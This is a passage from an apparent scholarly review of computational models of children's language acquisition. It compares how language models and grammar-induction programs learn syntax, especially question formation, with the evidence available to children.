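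Padovani and colleagues suspected that word frequency was distorting such comparisons. A model may get "the pilot smiles" right because "smiles" was frequent in its training text, and this verb is much more common in CHILDES than in Wikipedia. They therefore built FIT-CLAMS from nouns and verbs that occur in both sources and range from rare to frequent. They also kept the verb the same and changed the subject, as in "the farmer next to the guards arrives" and "the farmers next to the guards arrives". A model passes if it gives "arrives" a higher probability after the first subject. Models trained on Wikipedia still scored higher in all three languages, whether the test words were chosen to suit CHILDES or Wikipedia.

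Their explanation is that repetitive text lets a model rely on memorization, while varied text forces it to find general patterns. If so, the weaker models should depend more on the frequency of individual words. The correlation was in the predicted direction, but it was modest (−0.34) and could be due to chance. Adults also sometimes break agreement rules when they talk to small children, which may have made agreement harder to learn from CHILDES.

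The comparison is a reason for caution about programs that learn from newspapers or encyclopedias, because the same program might learn less from the speech that children hear. It is not evidence that this speech is a poor source for children to learn from, since they do learn agreement from it and can use the situation and the conversation as well as the words.

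## Memory, order of exposure and other developmental conditions

A program trained only on speech to children can still learn in a way that no child could. Three of Pinker's conditions (Time, Developmental and Cognitive) address this problem. To meet them, a program would have to learn from speech as it arrives, store no more than a child can remember, finish within a few years and pass through stages like a child's. Current programs fall well short of this, and most also get help that children do not.

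### Help that children do not get

| What programs often receive | What a child has |
|---|---|
| Separate words | A stream of sound with few pauses between words |
| Separate sentences | Pauses and changes of pitch, which are not always a reliable guide |
| Exact, permanent copies of every sentence | A memory that soon loses most of the exact wording |
| Several passes over the same text | One hearing of most sentences |
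| In some models, the words on both sides of a gap | Words in the order in which people say them |

Some programs manage without one of these aids. Hol-PCFG learned from Japanese characters without word boundaries, for example, but it still had separate sentences.

Bazin and colleagues report that most of the language models they reviewed went through their training text 3 to 10 times. Ten passes over 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, which a child who hears 17,267 words a day would need about 159 years to hear. The first two BabyLM competitions set no limit on passes, because their organisers reasoned that people remember what they have heard and can keep learning from it. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers did not justify this assumption. Later competitions allowed at most ten passes.

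Training a model on the same text repeatedly adds no new sentences, so the result can still support a claim that the text contains enough information to learn a rule, but it undermines the claim that a child could learn the rule from hearing the text once. The amount of computation also matters when the number of words is small. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training computation and the models' scores.

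Seeing the words after a gap may help too. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison, GPT-BERT, which learns partly by filling gaps, had the highest score on the BLiMP minimal pairs, 86%. The best model that saw only the preceding words, a GPT-2, scored 75%. Both were trained on 100 million words, but the texts were different, so gap-filling may not explain the whole difference.

### A limit on unfinished phrases

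Researchers have built into grammar induction a human limit on how many unfinished phrases a listener can keep in mind. "The cart the horse the man bought pulled broke" is grammatical but almost impossible to follow. Just before "man", the listener is holding three unfinished pieces: "the cart" and "the horse", which still need verbs, and "the", which needs a noun. Linguists call this structure centre-embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another. "The man bought the horse that pulled the cart that broke" describes the same events but never requires the listener to hold more than two unfinished pieces at once.

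In *Unsupervised Grammar Induction with Depth-bounded PCFG*, Jin, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2018) limited the depth of trees, meaning the number of levels in each tree. In a binary tree, a new level begins wherever the right half of a phrase starts with a phrase of two or more words. The tree [[the dog] slept] has one level, while [we [think [[the dog] slept]]] has two. According to an analysis they cite, 47% of sentences in the *Wall Street Journal* treebank need two levels, 38% need three and 6% need four.

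Their program learns an ordinary PCFG, then derives a restricted version that gives a probability of zero to every tree that is too deep and raises the probabilities of the others to compensate. The program analyses the sentences with the restricted version, counts the rules in the resulting trees and uses the counts to update the original grammar. Jin and colleagues compare the two grammars to Chomsky's distinction between competence, what speakers know, and performance, what they can do with that knowledge. The program has no built-in preference for left or right branching, and it learned small artificial languages of both kinds equally well.

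They also trained it on what adults said to Adam and Eve, two children in the CHILDES archive. They used Adam's data to choose the settings and Eve's for the final test. On 14,251 sentences from Eve's data, the program had an F1 of 71.6, compared with 65.6 for the best competing program. Right-branching trees scored 76.3, presumably because English speech to small children branches consistently to the right.

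A closer look at noun phrases reversed the ranking of two versions of the program, each with 15 categories:

| Depth limit | F1 on Adam's data | Noun phrases found in Eve's data | F1 for labelled noun phrases in Eve's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 63.2 | 75.7% | 28.7 |
| Two levels | 48.7 | 85.1% | 65.9 |

For the last column, Jin and colleagues used 4,000 annotated sentences to find which of the program's categories corresponded to noun phrases, then tested those categories on the remaining sentences. The version with the worse trees overall was much better at recognising noun phrases as a category. Right-branching trees contained only 64% of the noun phrases.

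### Scoring the labels as well

Jin and Schuler (2020), in *The Importance of Category Labels in Grammar Induction with Child-directed Utterances*, therefore scored the trees and their labels together:

score = recall × homogeneity

Homogeneity is 1 if each of the program's categories contains phrases of only one treebank category, and 0 if the program's categories are unrelated to the treebank's. For example, a program that finds 80% of the constituents and never puts different types of phrase in the same category scores 0.8. If it gives every phrase the same label, it scores 0. The measure does not penalise a program for dividing noun phrases into several categories, since linguists often make finer distinctions than a treebank does.

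The new measure changed which settings looked best. One setting controls whether a category tends to spread its probability over many rules or concentrate it on a few. On Adam's data, unlabelled F1 was highest when the probability was widely spread, but the trees were then almost purely right-branching and their labels bore little relation to linguists' labels. The labelled score was highest when each category used few rules, as in treebank grammars. The 73 categories of the Penn Treebank could form more than 28 million rules, but only 17,020 occur. The labelled score also peaked at 75 categories, while unlabelled F1 stopped improving at 30.

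Jin and Schuler then returned to the depth limit. On Adam's data, the labelled score was highest with a limit of three levels, and significantly higher than with no limit. They repeated the comparison on speech to Eve, to Tong, who was learning Mandarin, and to Leo, who was learning German. For all three children, both the labelled and unlabelled scores were better with a limit of three levels than with no limit. The reference trees for Mandarin and German came from an automatic parser, so those scores are less reliable than the English ones.

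Another experiment suggests how the limit helps. In *Depth-bounding is effective*, Jin and colleagues ran a program on newspaper sentences 20 times with the limit and 20 times without it. The best runs without a limit were about as good as any, but a limit of two levels made poor runs less common. Even without a limit, the program ended up giving most sentences two-level trees. The limit therefore seems to keep the search away from bad grammars rather than add information missing from the text, which already reflects the limited memories of the people who wrote it.

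A limit on memory matters for linguistic nativism because it is an inductive bias that helps with grammar without being specific to language. But the programs have this human-like limit only while they analyse a sentence. The 2018 program tested on Eve's data went through its text at least 500 times, for a total of more than 7 million sentence analyses. Jin and Schuler's program made 700 passes through its text. The researchers kept punctuation in the training text for both programs and used annotated trees to choose the settings.

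### Does a small memory help?

In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children may learn language well partly because their memories are limited, an idea known as "less is more". If adults put one ending on 70% of nouns and another on the rest, with no pattern, a learner who remembers all this may reproduce the mixture. But a child who mostly remembers the more common ending may use it everywhere, turning inconsistent speech into a rule. Experiments have found that children, but not adults, tend to regularise in this way.

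*The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (2017) calls this explanation domain-general, so similar behaviour should appear outside language. It also suggests that learners may have more difficulty retrieving rare forms than storing them.

*Beyond Static and Linear* (2026) also cites evidence that adults learned artificial languages better if they heard simplified examples first, and that a computer simulation learned rules of word formation better when its capacity was restricted. According to *What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?* (2025), Jeffrey Elman found that neural networks generalised better about syntax if they began with short, simple sequences.

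These results support two different proposals, one that learners benefit from simple input at first and the other that they benefit from a small memory. A child may have both advantages, since adults use simpler sentences with younger children. In a computer experiment, a researcher can vary one without changing the other.

### Putting the sentences in order

Most of the work in the BabyLM competitions has tested the first proposal. A curriculum presents training material in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Participants have ranked sentences by length, variety of vocabulary and depth of grammatical structure. According to Bazin and colleagues, these hand-made orders did not consistently improve results.

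*CLIMB* (2023) tested three kinds of curriculum with a 10-million-word text. One limited the vocabulary early in training, another changed the order of the examples, and the third varied the task by having the model predict word classes as well as words. None consistently improved on ordinary training, though they produced small gains on some tests. Careful choices about the model's design and training settings helped more.

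*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the first competition. The most consistent gains came from changes to the models, their training tasks, the preparation of the text and the training settings, although one curriculum also brought a significant improvement. Later competitors had more success with orders that depend on the model, such as ranking examples by how much they influence its predictions. These orders are hard to offer as an account of what children experience, because parents cannot choose sentences by measuring their effect on a child's brain.

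The weak results of hand-made curricula undermine the simple idea that a child's main advantage over a language model is hearing easy sentences first. They do not refute "less is more", because a model that reads short sentences first still has its full memory. Repeated passes through the data also make the order less meaningful, since a model that has finished the hard sentences may start again with the easy ones.

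### Do models and children learn in the same order?

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text and tested them every 100 steps on 96 sets of questions about syntax and meaning. The models differed only in their random starting points and the order of their data. They learned the tested skills in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

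The researchers compared three of these skills with data on 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to nearly six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "what", then relative clauses such as "that I saw". In 46 of the 48 models, subject-verb agreement reached the researchers' threshold first in simple sentences, then in questions, then across relative clauses, matching the children's order. About 8 models would be expected to match it by chance.

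The match is less impressive than it sounds, because children and models were tested differently. A child counted as having learned a construction if it appeared in a recorded sample, which contained 151 utterances on average. A model only had to choose the correct verb form in more than 55% of pairs. When matching the verb to the nearest noun gave the wrong form, the models did no better than chance with relative clauses and barely reached chance with questions. They had therefore passed the later stages largely by using this shortcut. Simple sentences are also more common than nested ones, so frequency alone could produce the same order in very different learners.

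Evanson and colleagues also found that the models learned all the skills in parallel. Even the skills they mastered last usually began to improve within the first 300 steps. Researchers cannot easily tell from recordings whether children also learn in parallel, because a child may partly learn a construction long before saying it.

Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, examined rarer patterns in eight models trained on at most 10 or 100 million words. They hid a word in a sentence and measured the probability the model gave it. The best model, the larger version of GPT-BERT, gave the two words of "let alone" an average probability of about 94% each, but gave the words of "much less" in the same sense only 62% and 52%. Its training text contained "much less" 765 times and "let alone" 439 times, but only about 100 of the uses of "much less" had this sense.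 Most of the rest were ordinary comparisons like "John worked much less than Mary". A model's early learning therefore depends on how often a pattern occurs and how easily it can be confused with another.

The same model was barely better than chance at telling figurative uses of idioms from literal ones. This may resemble human learning, since people acquire many idioms late. But Rozner and colleagues tested models only after training, so their results are only indirect evidence about the order of learning.

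The order can depend on the training text as well. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026), models trained on child-directed speech learned verb meanings further ahead of syntax than models trained on written text. Models trained on adult conversation fell in between. The lead was measured as a ratio, so a large lead for meaning may partly reflect poor learning of syntax.

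### Releasing grammar in stages

Some nativists believe that children are born with grammatical categories that become available only gradually. Marcheva-Nash, Salhan and Sun (2026) used grammar induction to compare two proposed orders in which the categories might emerge, in *A computational operationalisation of competing maturational theories of syntactic development*. In the "growing" order, simple noun and verb phrases come first, followed by modifiers, tense, and then questions and subordinate clauses. The "inward" order begins with interjections and other material used to manage a conversation, and ends with modifiers and fuller verb phrases.

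The program learned from 126,152 sentences of child-directed speech, divided into morphemes. It received all the rules in advance, taken from annotated trees, and had to learn only their probabilities. At each stage more rules became available, and the probabilities learned so far served as the starting point for the next stage. The table shows the settings that gave the growing order its highest F1:

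| Order | F1 | Log-probability of children's own sentences, adjusted for length | Difference from the treebank's rule probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules at once | 80.0 | −6.03 | 0.19 |
| Growing | 81.2 | −6.05 | 0.26 |
| Inward | 79.4 | −6.09 | 0.27 |

Higher numbers are better in the first two columns, and lower numbers are better in the last. Across 72 combinations of settings, the growing order did significantly better than the inward order on all three measures, but the typical difference in F1 was only about half a point. The inward order may have done worse mainly because the program had so little time to learn about verb phrases.

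The case for having stages at all is weaker. The growing order gave a slightly higher F1 than releasing all the rules at once, but it did worse on the other two measures, and this was true of all ten of its best settings. Marcheva-Nash and colleagues built the stages into the experiment, so it cannot show whether stages would arise without being imposed. They note that the same method could test theories in which the order comes from experience instead of biology.

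### What text leaves out

A transcript omits much of what a child could use. Pauses and changes of pitch can help mark phrases, and punctuation only partly replaces them. Adults also point at things, look at them and respond to what a child has just said. A program that reads text cannot ask a question or notice that someone has misunderstood it.

Portelance, Reddy and O'Donnell (2024), in *Reframing linguistic bootstrapping as joint inference using visually-grounded grammar induction models*, added pictures to grammar induction. Some psychologists think children use meaning to work out syntax, while others think they use syntax to work out the meaning of new words. Portelance and colleagues propose that children learn syntax and word meanings together, and that learning each makes the other easier to learn.

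Their material was 10,020 clip-art scenes, each with six sentences such as "Mike was startled by the snake". A neural network first learned to represent the scenes without any words or labels. The program then learned a compound PCFG, the kind Kim and colleagues introduced, while also matching stretches of each sentence to its scene. For each stretch, it tried to reduce this cost:

P(constituent) × [max(0, ε + s(other stretch, scene) − s(stretch, scene)) + max(0, ε + s(stretch, other scene) − s(stretch, scene))]

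Here s measures similarity, ε is a fixed margin, and the "other" stretch and scene come from a different example. The loss is low if a stretch fits its own scene much better than it fits another. Training therefore favours grammars in which stretches like "the snake" are constituents. The grammar also determines which stretches the program gives most weight to when it learns word meanings.

The results on new sentences, with verbs that had occurred in training, were:

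| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Words and pictures together | 90 |
| Pictures first, grammar added halfway | 75 |
| Grammar first, pictures added halfway | 42 |
| Right-branching trees | 85 |

The program that started with grammar alone never recovered, even after it received the pictures, because it had already settled on a poor grammar, much as expectation-maximization can get stuck after a bad start. But its word classes were almost as consistent as those of the joint learner. Pictures therefore improved the trees far more than the word classes, although the best-known theory of how meaning helps with syntax concerns learning classes such as nouns and verbs.

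The joint learner scored only five points above right-branching trees, and the sentences described a small world of cartoon characters and objects. Earlier studies with photographs and captions had found smaller gains from images. Portelance and colleagues suggest that clip art may have made the objects easier to identify, and that captions are less useful for learning grammar because many have no main verb. The benefit of images to language models is less clear. The second BabyLM competition added a track with images, and its organisers concluded that using the images effectively remained a significant challenge.

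Blind children acquire syntax, so sight is not necessary, even if it helps. But they can still connect words with what they touch, hear and do, and they take part in conversations, so their success is not evidence that a child could learn a language from text alone.

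## Question formation as a test case

The best-known example in the debate about the poverty of the stimulus is how English forms yes/no questions. Speakers move an auxiliary verb, such as "is", "has" or "can", to the front of the sentence, so "The student is hungry" becomes "Is the student hungry?" Two rules describe this equally well. The linear rule fronts the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule fronts the auxiliary of the main clause. They can give different results when the sentence has a second auxiliary:

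| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| The student is hungry. | Is the student hungry? | Is the student hungry? |
| The student who is in the garden is hungry. | Is the student who in the garden is hungry? | Is the student who is in the garden hungry? |
| The student is feeding the cat that is in the garden. | Is the student feeding the cat that is in the garden? | Is the student feeding the cat that is in the garden? |

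The two rules give different results only in the middle row, because only that row has another auxiliary before the main one. A child must therefore either hear questions whose subject contains a relative clause with its own auxiliary or work out the rule from something else. The linear rule also looks simpler, since it refers only to word order, while the hierarchical rule requires the child to divide the sentence into phrases. Chomsky suggested in 1971 that a person might go through life without ever hearing a question that distinguishes the two rules. He argued that if children still never use the linear rule, they must be born expecting rules to depend on structure.

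There are more candidates than these two rules. Legate and Yang point out that a learner without prior knowledge would also have to reject "front the last auxiliary", which gives the right question in the middle row but not in the bottom one. They add deliberately odd rules, such as fronting the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number.

### What children say

Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, tested whether children ever use the linear rule. They prompted thirty children, aged from three years and two months to just under six, with instructions such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". No child produced the error that the linear rule predicts, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" In another experiment, the children's rule did not depend on the meaning of the subject. Crain and Nakayama concluded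 that children "unerringly" form rules that depend on structure.

The children did make many other errors, such as "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" *How poor is the stimulus* (Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues, 2023) considers most of these errors compatible with a hierarchical rule. The child could have copied the main auxiliary to the front without dropping the original. But *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) notes that such an error might also fit a linear rule. Both auxiliaries are "is", so it is unclear which one the child copied.

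The choice of "is" causes another problem. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine point out in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint* (2008) that simple neural networks also avoid errors like "Is the boy who smoking is crazy?", using only the surface patterns in their training text. Hardly anyone says "who smoking", so a child could avoid the error without knowing anything about clauses. But "who run" is a normal sequence, as in "people who run". When Ambridge and colleagues tested six- and seven-year-olds with auxiliaries other than "is", the children got only about 65% of the complex questions right and occasionally made errors such as "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?"

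Such errors are still rare, so children clearly do not follow the linear rule in general. But the evidence no longer supports the claim that they avoid it "unerringly", and they master question formation later than the ages in the 1987 experiment suggest.

### How often children hear the telling sentences

Pullum and Scholz tried to show that children's input does contain the decisive sentences. Following Geoffrey Sampson, they counted questions with words like "how" and "where" as well as yes/no questions. One example is "How could anyone that was awake not hear that?" In the corresponding statement, "Anyone that was awake could not hear that", the first auxiliary is "was", but the question fronts "could".

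They found five such sentences among the first 500 questions in a *Wall Street Journal* corpus, including one about whether "a young professional who lives in a bachelor condo" is middle-class. Since newspapers are a poor guide to what toddlers hear, they also checked a recording of a girl called Nina from the CHILDES archive and found three more, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" They estimated that such sentences make up between 0.1% and 1% of those children hear.

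Legate and Yang replied that this recording had more of these sentences than any of the other 55 in Nina's collection. They counted all of them, along with those of another child, Adam:

| Child | Adults' sentences | Telling yes/no questions | Telling questions with "where", "what" etc. | Share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 0 | 14 | 0.030% |
| Adam | 20,372 | 0 | 4 | 0.020% |

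Legate and Yang's own figures, 0.068% and 0.045%, are shares of questions only, although later papers often quote them as shares of all sentences. Some of the 18 examples are also doubtful. In "What's that you're drawing?", a child might take "what" as the subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved past a subject and the sentence gives no evidence about the rule. Yes/no questions of the decisive type are even rarer. In 2004, Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances to children and found one.

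To decide whether this is enough, Legate and Yang compared it with the evidence for another fact that children learn at around the same age. English-speaking children often leave out subjects until about their third birthday. Linguists think they learn that English requires a subject from sentences such as "There is a cat", in which "there" refers to nothing. These make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. The sentences that reveal the basic word order of Dutch and German are about as common, and children master it at about the same age. French children learn where to put the verb earlier, by 18 months, and about 7% of their input is evidence for it. Legate and Yang argue that if children learned the question rule from direct evidence by age three, that evidence should also make up about 1.2% of their input. It is about 40 times rarer than that in what Nina heard and 60 times rarer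 in what Adam heard.

This is a sensible way to replace "rare" with a number, but the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that children know the rule at three years and two months, the age of the youngest child in Crain and Nakayama's experiment. Yang and colleagues say children use the rule consistently from about four years and seven months, and the errors at ages six and seven suggest that learning continues later still. If children learn the rule later, they could learn it from rarer evidence. The second assumption is that only direct evidence counts. Perfors and colleagues object that children may learn a good deal from other kinds of sentence.

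Rare sentences can also add up to a considerable number. Johnson cites an estimate that a child hears 4.28 million sentences. At the combined rate for Nina and Adam, about 1,150 of those would be informative. But nine of Nina's fourteen informative sentences begin with "where", and a child might learn "where's the …" as a fixed opening without connecting it to yes/no questions.

Yang and colleagues' 2026 figure of 0.22% is no reason to reject Legate and Yang's much lower counts for speech to children, because it measures something else. It comes from an automatic filter meant to remove direct evidence from training text. The filter deliberately caught too much, removing any sentence that looked like a question and seemed to have a relative clause attached to its subject. Yang and colleagues also ran it on their 100-million-word mixture, only 9% of which came from CHILDES.

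### Word pairs that happen to help

If direct evidence is so scarce, empiricists need a learner that can learn without it. In 2005, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen proposed a very simple one, which counted which words follow which in speech to children and used the counts to calculate the probability of a correct and an incorrect question. Their models classified 96% of the test sentences correctly.

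A bigram model, the simplest kind they used, multiplies the probability of each word given the word before it. The two versions of the question about the student share most of their word pairs, which cancel out when one divides one probability by the other:

P(correct) / P(incorrect) = [P(is | who) × P(in | is) × P(hungry | garden)] / [P(in | who) × P(is | garden) × P(hungry | is)]

The correct version contains one unlikely pair, "garden hungry", but it can still score higher than the incorrect version if "who is" is much more common than "who in". "Who is" is common in speech to children because adults ask questions like "Who is that?" But English just happens to use the same word to ask those questions and to introduce a relative clause, as in "the student who is in the garden".

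Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed in 2008 that the models had succeeded because of accidents like this. Clark and Eyraud, in *Learning Auxiliary Fronting with Grammatical Inference*, had already cited an earlier version of this critique and called the cause a "phonological coincidence". The models also did not succeed on other types of sentence. A child who relied on word pairs might therefore avoid the error in the famous example without knowing how to form questions.

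The episode also changed what counts as a good test. A model must choose the right question from a pair to count as knowing the rule, as Yedetore and colleagues put it, but it can do so for the wrong reason. The same doubt applies to John Lewis and Jeffrey Elman's 2001 neural network, which was trained on artificial sentences. It gave higher probabilities to questions like "Is the boy who is smoking hungry?" than to incorrect versions, although its training data contained no questions of that type. Perfors and colleagues accept the result but object that it is hard to tell what such a network has learned about structure.

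### Deriving the question from simpler sentences

Clark and Eyraud took a different approach in 2006. Their learner for substitutable languages treats strings as interchangeable everywhere once they have appeared in the same context. They gave it five statements and one question: "the man died", "the man who is hungry died", "the man is hungry", "the man is ordering dinner", "the man ordered dinner" and "is the man hungry ?"

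None of these is a question with a relative clause, but the learner can build one in two steps:

1. "The man" and "the man who is hungry" both occur before "died", so they are interchangeable. Replacing one with the other in "is the man hungry ?" gives "is the man who is hungry hungry ?"
2. "Hungry" and "ordering dinner" both occur after "the man is", so they are interchangeable too. Replacing the last "hungry" gives "is the man who is hungry ordering dinner ?"

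The learner does not generate "is the man who hungry is ordering dinner ?" It never moves an auxiliary, so it does not have to choose between a rule that fronts the first auxiliary and one that fronts the main-clause auxiliary. Clark and Eyraud think participants in the debate assumed that speakers derive questions from statements, when the two might be related only in meaning. They also conclude that the dispute over how often children hear sentences that distinguish the two rules is irrelevant, because the learner succeeded without any.

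In a second test, the learner received short sentences about the weather, including "it has rained", "it may have rained" and "it has been raining". "Has" and "may have" both fit between "it" and "rained", so the learner could produce "it may have been raining", which it had not seen. It correctly excluded "it may have been rained".

The step that makes the first example work also makes the learner overgeneralize. If its input includes "the man looks hungry", it will accept "the man looks ordering dinner" as grammatical, because it already treats "hungry" and "ordering dinner" as interchangeable. Clark and Eyraud acknowledge that the grammars from these examples generate far too many sentences, and that with more realistic input the learner would eventually produce the incorrect questions as well. The experiment therefore refutes the claim that a learner must hear a construction to learn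 it, but it doesn't show that this learner, or a child, could learn the English rule from real speech. How often children hear sentences that reveal the rule may still matter for learners that don't make such a strong assumption about which phrases are interchangeable.

### Choosing between types of grammar

Perfors and colleagues asked more generally whether speech to children would lead a learner to represent sentences as nested phrases rather than simple sequences, if the learner could use either and started with no preference. They took 21,671 sentences that adults said to Adam and replaced the words with categories such as noun and auxiliary, which left 2,336 different sentence patterns.

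The study compared four types of grammar. A flat grammar is a list of the patterns that have occurred. A one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. A regular grammar builds sentences from one end to the other and cannot reuse a phrase freely in different positions. A context-free grammar can describe a noun phrase once and use it as a subject, as an object or after a preposition.

Each grammar's score is its prior times its likelihood, as in Bayes's rule, and the prior favours grammars that take fewer choices to write down. Since the probabilities are tiny, Perfors and colleagues give their logarithms, which one adds instead of multiplying. Numbers closer to zero are better:

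| Grammar | Rules | Log prior | Log likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (a list) | 2,336 | −67,612 | −18,118 | −85,730 |
| One-state (anything goes) | 25 | −257 | −40,108 | −40,365 |
| Best regular | 169 | −2,083 | −25,696 | −27,779 |
| Smaller context-free | 69 | −827 | −27,312 | −28,139 |
| Larger context-free | 120 | −1,567 | −26,111 | −27,678 |

The list fits the data best because it assigns no probability to patterns that never occurred, but it is enormously complex. The one-state grammar is extremely simple but fits badly. The two strongest candidates are the best regular grammar and the larger context-free one. The regular grammar's log likelihood is higher by 415, but its log prior is lower by 516 because it needs extra rules to describe similar phrases again in different positions. The context-free grammar's total is therefore higher by 101, which makes it about 7 ×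 10⁴³ times as probable.

The result depends on the amount of data. The list scores best with the eight most frequent patterns, and the one-state grammar scores best with the 37 or 67 most frequent. Context-free grammars score best from 268 patterns onwards. When Perfors and colleagues divided the data by Adam's age, a context-free grammar scored best even on the first hour of conversation, recorded when he was two years and three months old. They do not infer that a two-year-old could reach this conclusion in an hour, because a child would first have to know the word classes and be able to analyse fairly complex sentences.

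This preference also affects which questions the learner accepts. Adam's data include "Eagles that are alive can fly" and simple questions, but no question of the decisive type. Both context-free grammars nevertheless accept "Can eagles that are alive fly?" and reject "Are eagles that alive can fly?" They have a rule for questions that begin with an auxiliary and a noun phrase, and a noun phrase can contain a relative clause. The regular grammars reject both questions. The largest of them, for example, allows a noun phrase with a relative clause only in positions where one occurred in the data, and none occurred between a fronted auxiliary and its verb. So a learner could get these questions right by learning from thousands of other sentences. Legate and Yang's comparison leaves out this kind of indirect evidence.

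The main weakness is that the learner did not find these grammars. Perfors and colleagues wrote the context-free grammars by hand, using their knowledge of linguistics, and an automatic search only adjusted them. They reply that this does not affect the comparison, because a better context-free grammar would only increase the lead. A better regular grammar could narrow it, but several kinds of search failed to find one. After the searches, the context-free lead over the best regular grammar had grown from 101 to 311. This is a good defence of the claim about what the data favour, but it leaves open whether any learner could discover such a grammar among all the possible ones. The history of expectation-maximization gives reason to doubt that one could.

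Other decisions also helped. The researchers supplied the word classes and removed about 4,000 sentences, mostly complex ones that were hard to write grammars for. They also counted each sentence pattern once, however often it occurred. When they counted every occurrence, the ranking reversed and all three regular grammars beat both context-free ones. Counting this way gave almost ten times as much data but no more variety, so a close fit mattered more than simplicity. Perfors and colleagues argue that people repeat sentences like "How's it going?" from memory, so repetitions are weak evidence about the grammar. A model that allows for such stored sentences ranked the larger context-free grammar first again, at −133,659 against −133,958, although they could search only some of the ways to divide sentences between memory and grammar.

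Choosing a type of grammar also does not amount to learning the fronting rule. As Berwick and colleagues objected, a learner could know that sentences consist of nested phrases and still front the first auxiliary. Perfors and colleagues say they are not trying to explain how children learn that rule. Their grammars have no rule that relates a question to a statement and treat "can", "do" and "is" as one category, so they cannot capture the English auxiliary system. The larger context-free grammar also accepted 84 of the 191 ungrammatical patterns found in the recordings, compared with 72 for the best regular grammar in the table.

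### Neural networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues removed most of this help. They took 9.6 million words from the North American part of CHILDES, leaving out the children's own speech, and set aside a tenth for tuning and testing. They trained two kinds of neural network on the rest, without word classes or ready-made grammars. Neither kind has a built-in preference for nested phrases. The LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. The transformer, the design behind current large language models, can look back at any earlier word directly.

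Both learned to predict speech to children better than a model that counts five-word sequences, with perplexities of about 20 against 24. On Zorro, the collection of minimal pairs, most runs scored above 90% on each grammatical topic. Yedetore and colleagues then gave them six versions of each question and recorded which one they found most probable. For "The dog who has seen a boy did try", the choices were as follows, with averages over ten runs:

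| Question | Auxiliary at the front | Auxiliary dropped | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the dog who has seen a boy try? (correct) | Main | Main | 12% | 6% |
| Did the dog who has seen a boy did try? | Main | None | 14% | 21% |
| Did the dog who seen a boy did try? | Main | First | 14% | 16% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy try? | First | Main | 39% | 31% |
| Has the dog who has seen a boy did try? | First | None | 20% | 25% |
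| Has the dog who seen a boy did try? (linear rule) | First | First | 1% | 1% |

A model that chose at random would pick the correct question 17% of the time, so both kinds of network did worse than chance and clearly had not learned the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues describe their behaviour as closer to the linear rule, but the table supports this only in part. The networks chose a question with the first auxiliary at the front in 60% and 57% of cases, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and almost never chose the question that follows the linear rule completely. They most often chose a question that combined the two rules, with the first auxiliary at the front and the main one missing.

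The networks also tended to avoid questions in which the relative clause had lost its auxiliary, choosing them in 15% and 17% of cases when chance would give 33%. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study avoided the same error. The networks probably did so just because "who seen" is an unlikely sequence in any sentence, which is another reason not to infer too much from the absence of that error in children.

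Because the rule relates statements to questions, Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to turn statements into questions. They used 10,870 pairs drawn from real yes/no questions to children, such as "you can spell your name" and "can you spell your name?" On ordinary new examples, the networks chose the correct first word almost every time. On statements like "a boy who is playing can try", they began with the first auxiliary more often than with the main one. Training them first on the whole corpus, where other constructions might have provided indirect evidence, made the LSTMs slightly more hierarchical and the transformers less hierarchical.

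However, the networks' choice of first word depended on which auxiliaries the statement contained, so they were not simply following one wrong rule. With some pairs, they usually began the question with the same auxiliary whichever clause it came from, and with others, they usually began with one that was not in the statement. Such a learner may be acquiring habits about individual words, a possibility that the traditional choice between two rules leaves out.

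How much this supports nativism depends on whether other learners could do better. Yedetore and colleagues conclude that capturing the statistics of speech to children is not enough to make a learner generalize as children do. They cannot tell from their results whether some other general-purpose learner would succeed, but they lean towards the view that a bias for hierarchical structure is necessary. They reason that LSTMs and transformers were the best available general-purpose models of text, so these models should have detected any clear evidence for the rule in the text.

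Perfors and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt this inference. The speech Adam heard comes from the same archive, and it favoured nested phrases when the learner was given word classes and suitable grammars to choose from. The evidence may therefore be present in a form that these networks do not use. The networks' training text was also slightly smaller than the 10 to 33 million words that Yedetore and colleagues estimate American children hear by age three. Like any transcript, it left out intonation and the situation in which the words were spoken.

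Networks trained on huge amounts of internet text have done well on tests of yes/no questions, but their designs and the tests also differed, so the training text may not be the only reason. The training method matters too. According to Yang and colleagues, transformers have usually failed when researchers trained them only to convert one sentence into another. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues found in 2025 that transformers did better when trained as language models, which learn to predict the words of a text. Other researchers have improved results with much longer training, text with richer syntax, and information about meaning.

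Predicting words is not enough, since Yedetore and colleagues' networks did that in both experiments. Most of the successes also come from artificial data, where researchers decide which constructions the network encounters and how often. In Yang and colleagues' own test, which used a more natural mixture of speech and simple writing, transformers chose the correct question only slightly more often than chance.

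## Rules with little evidence in children's input

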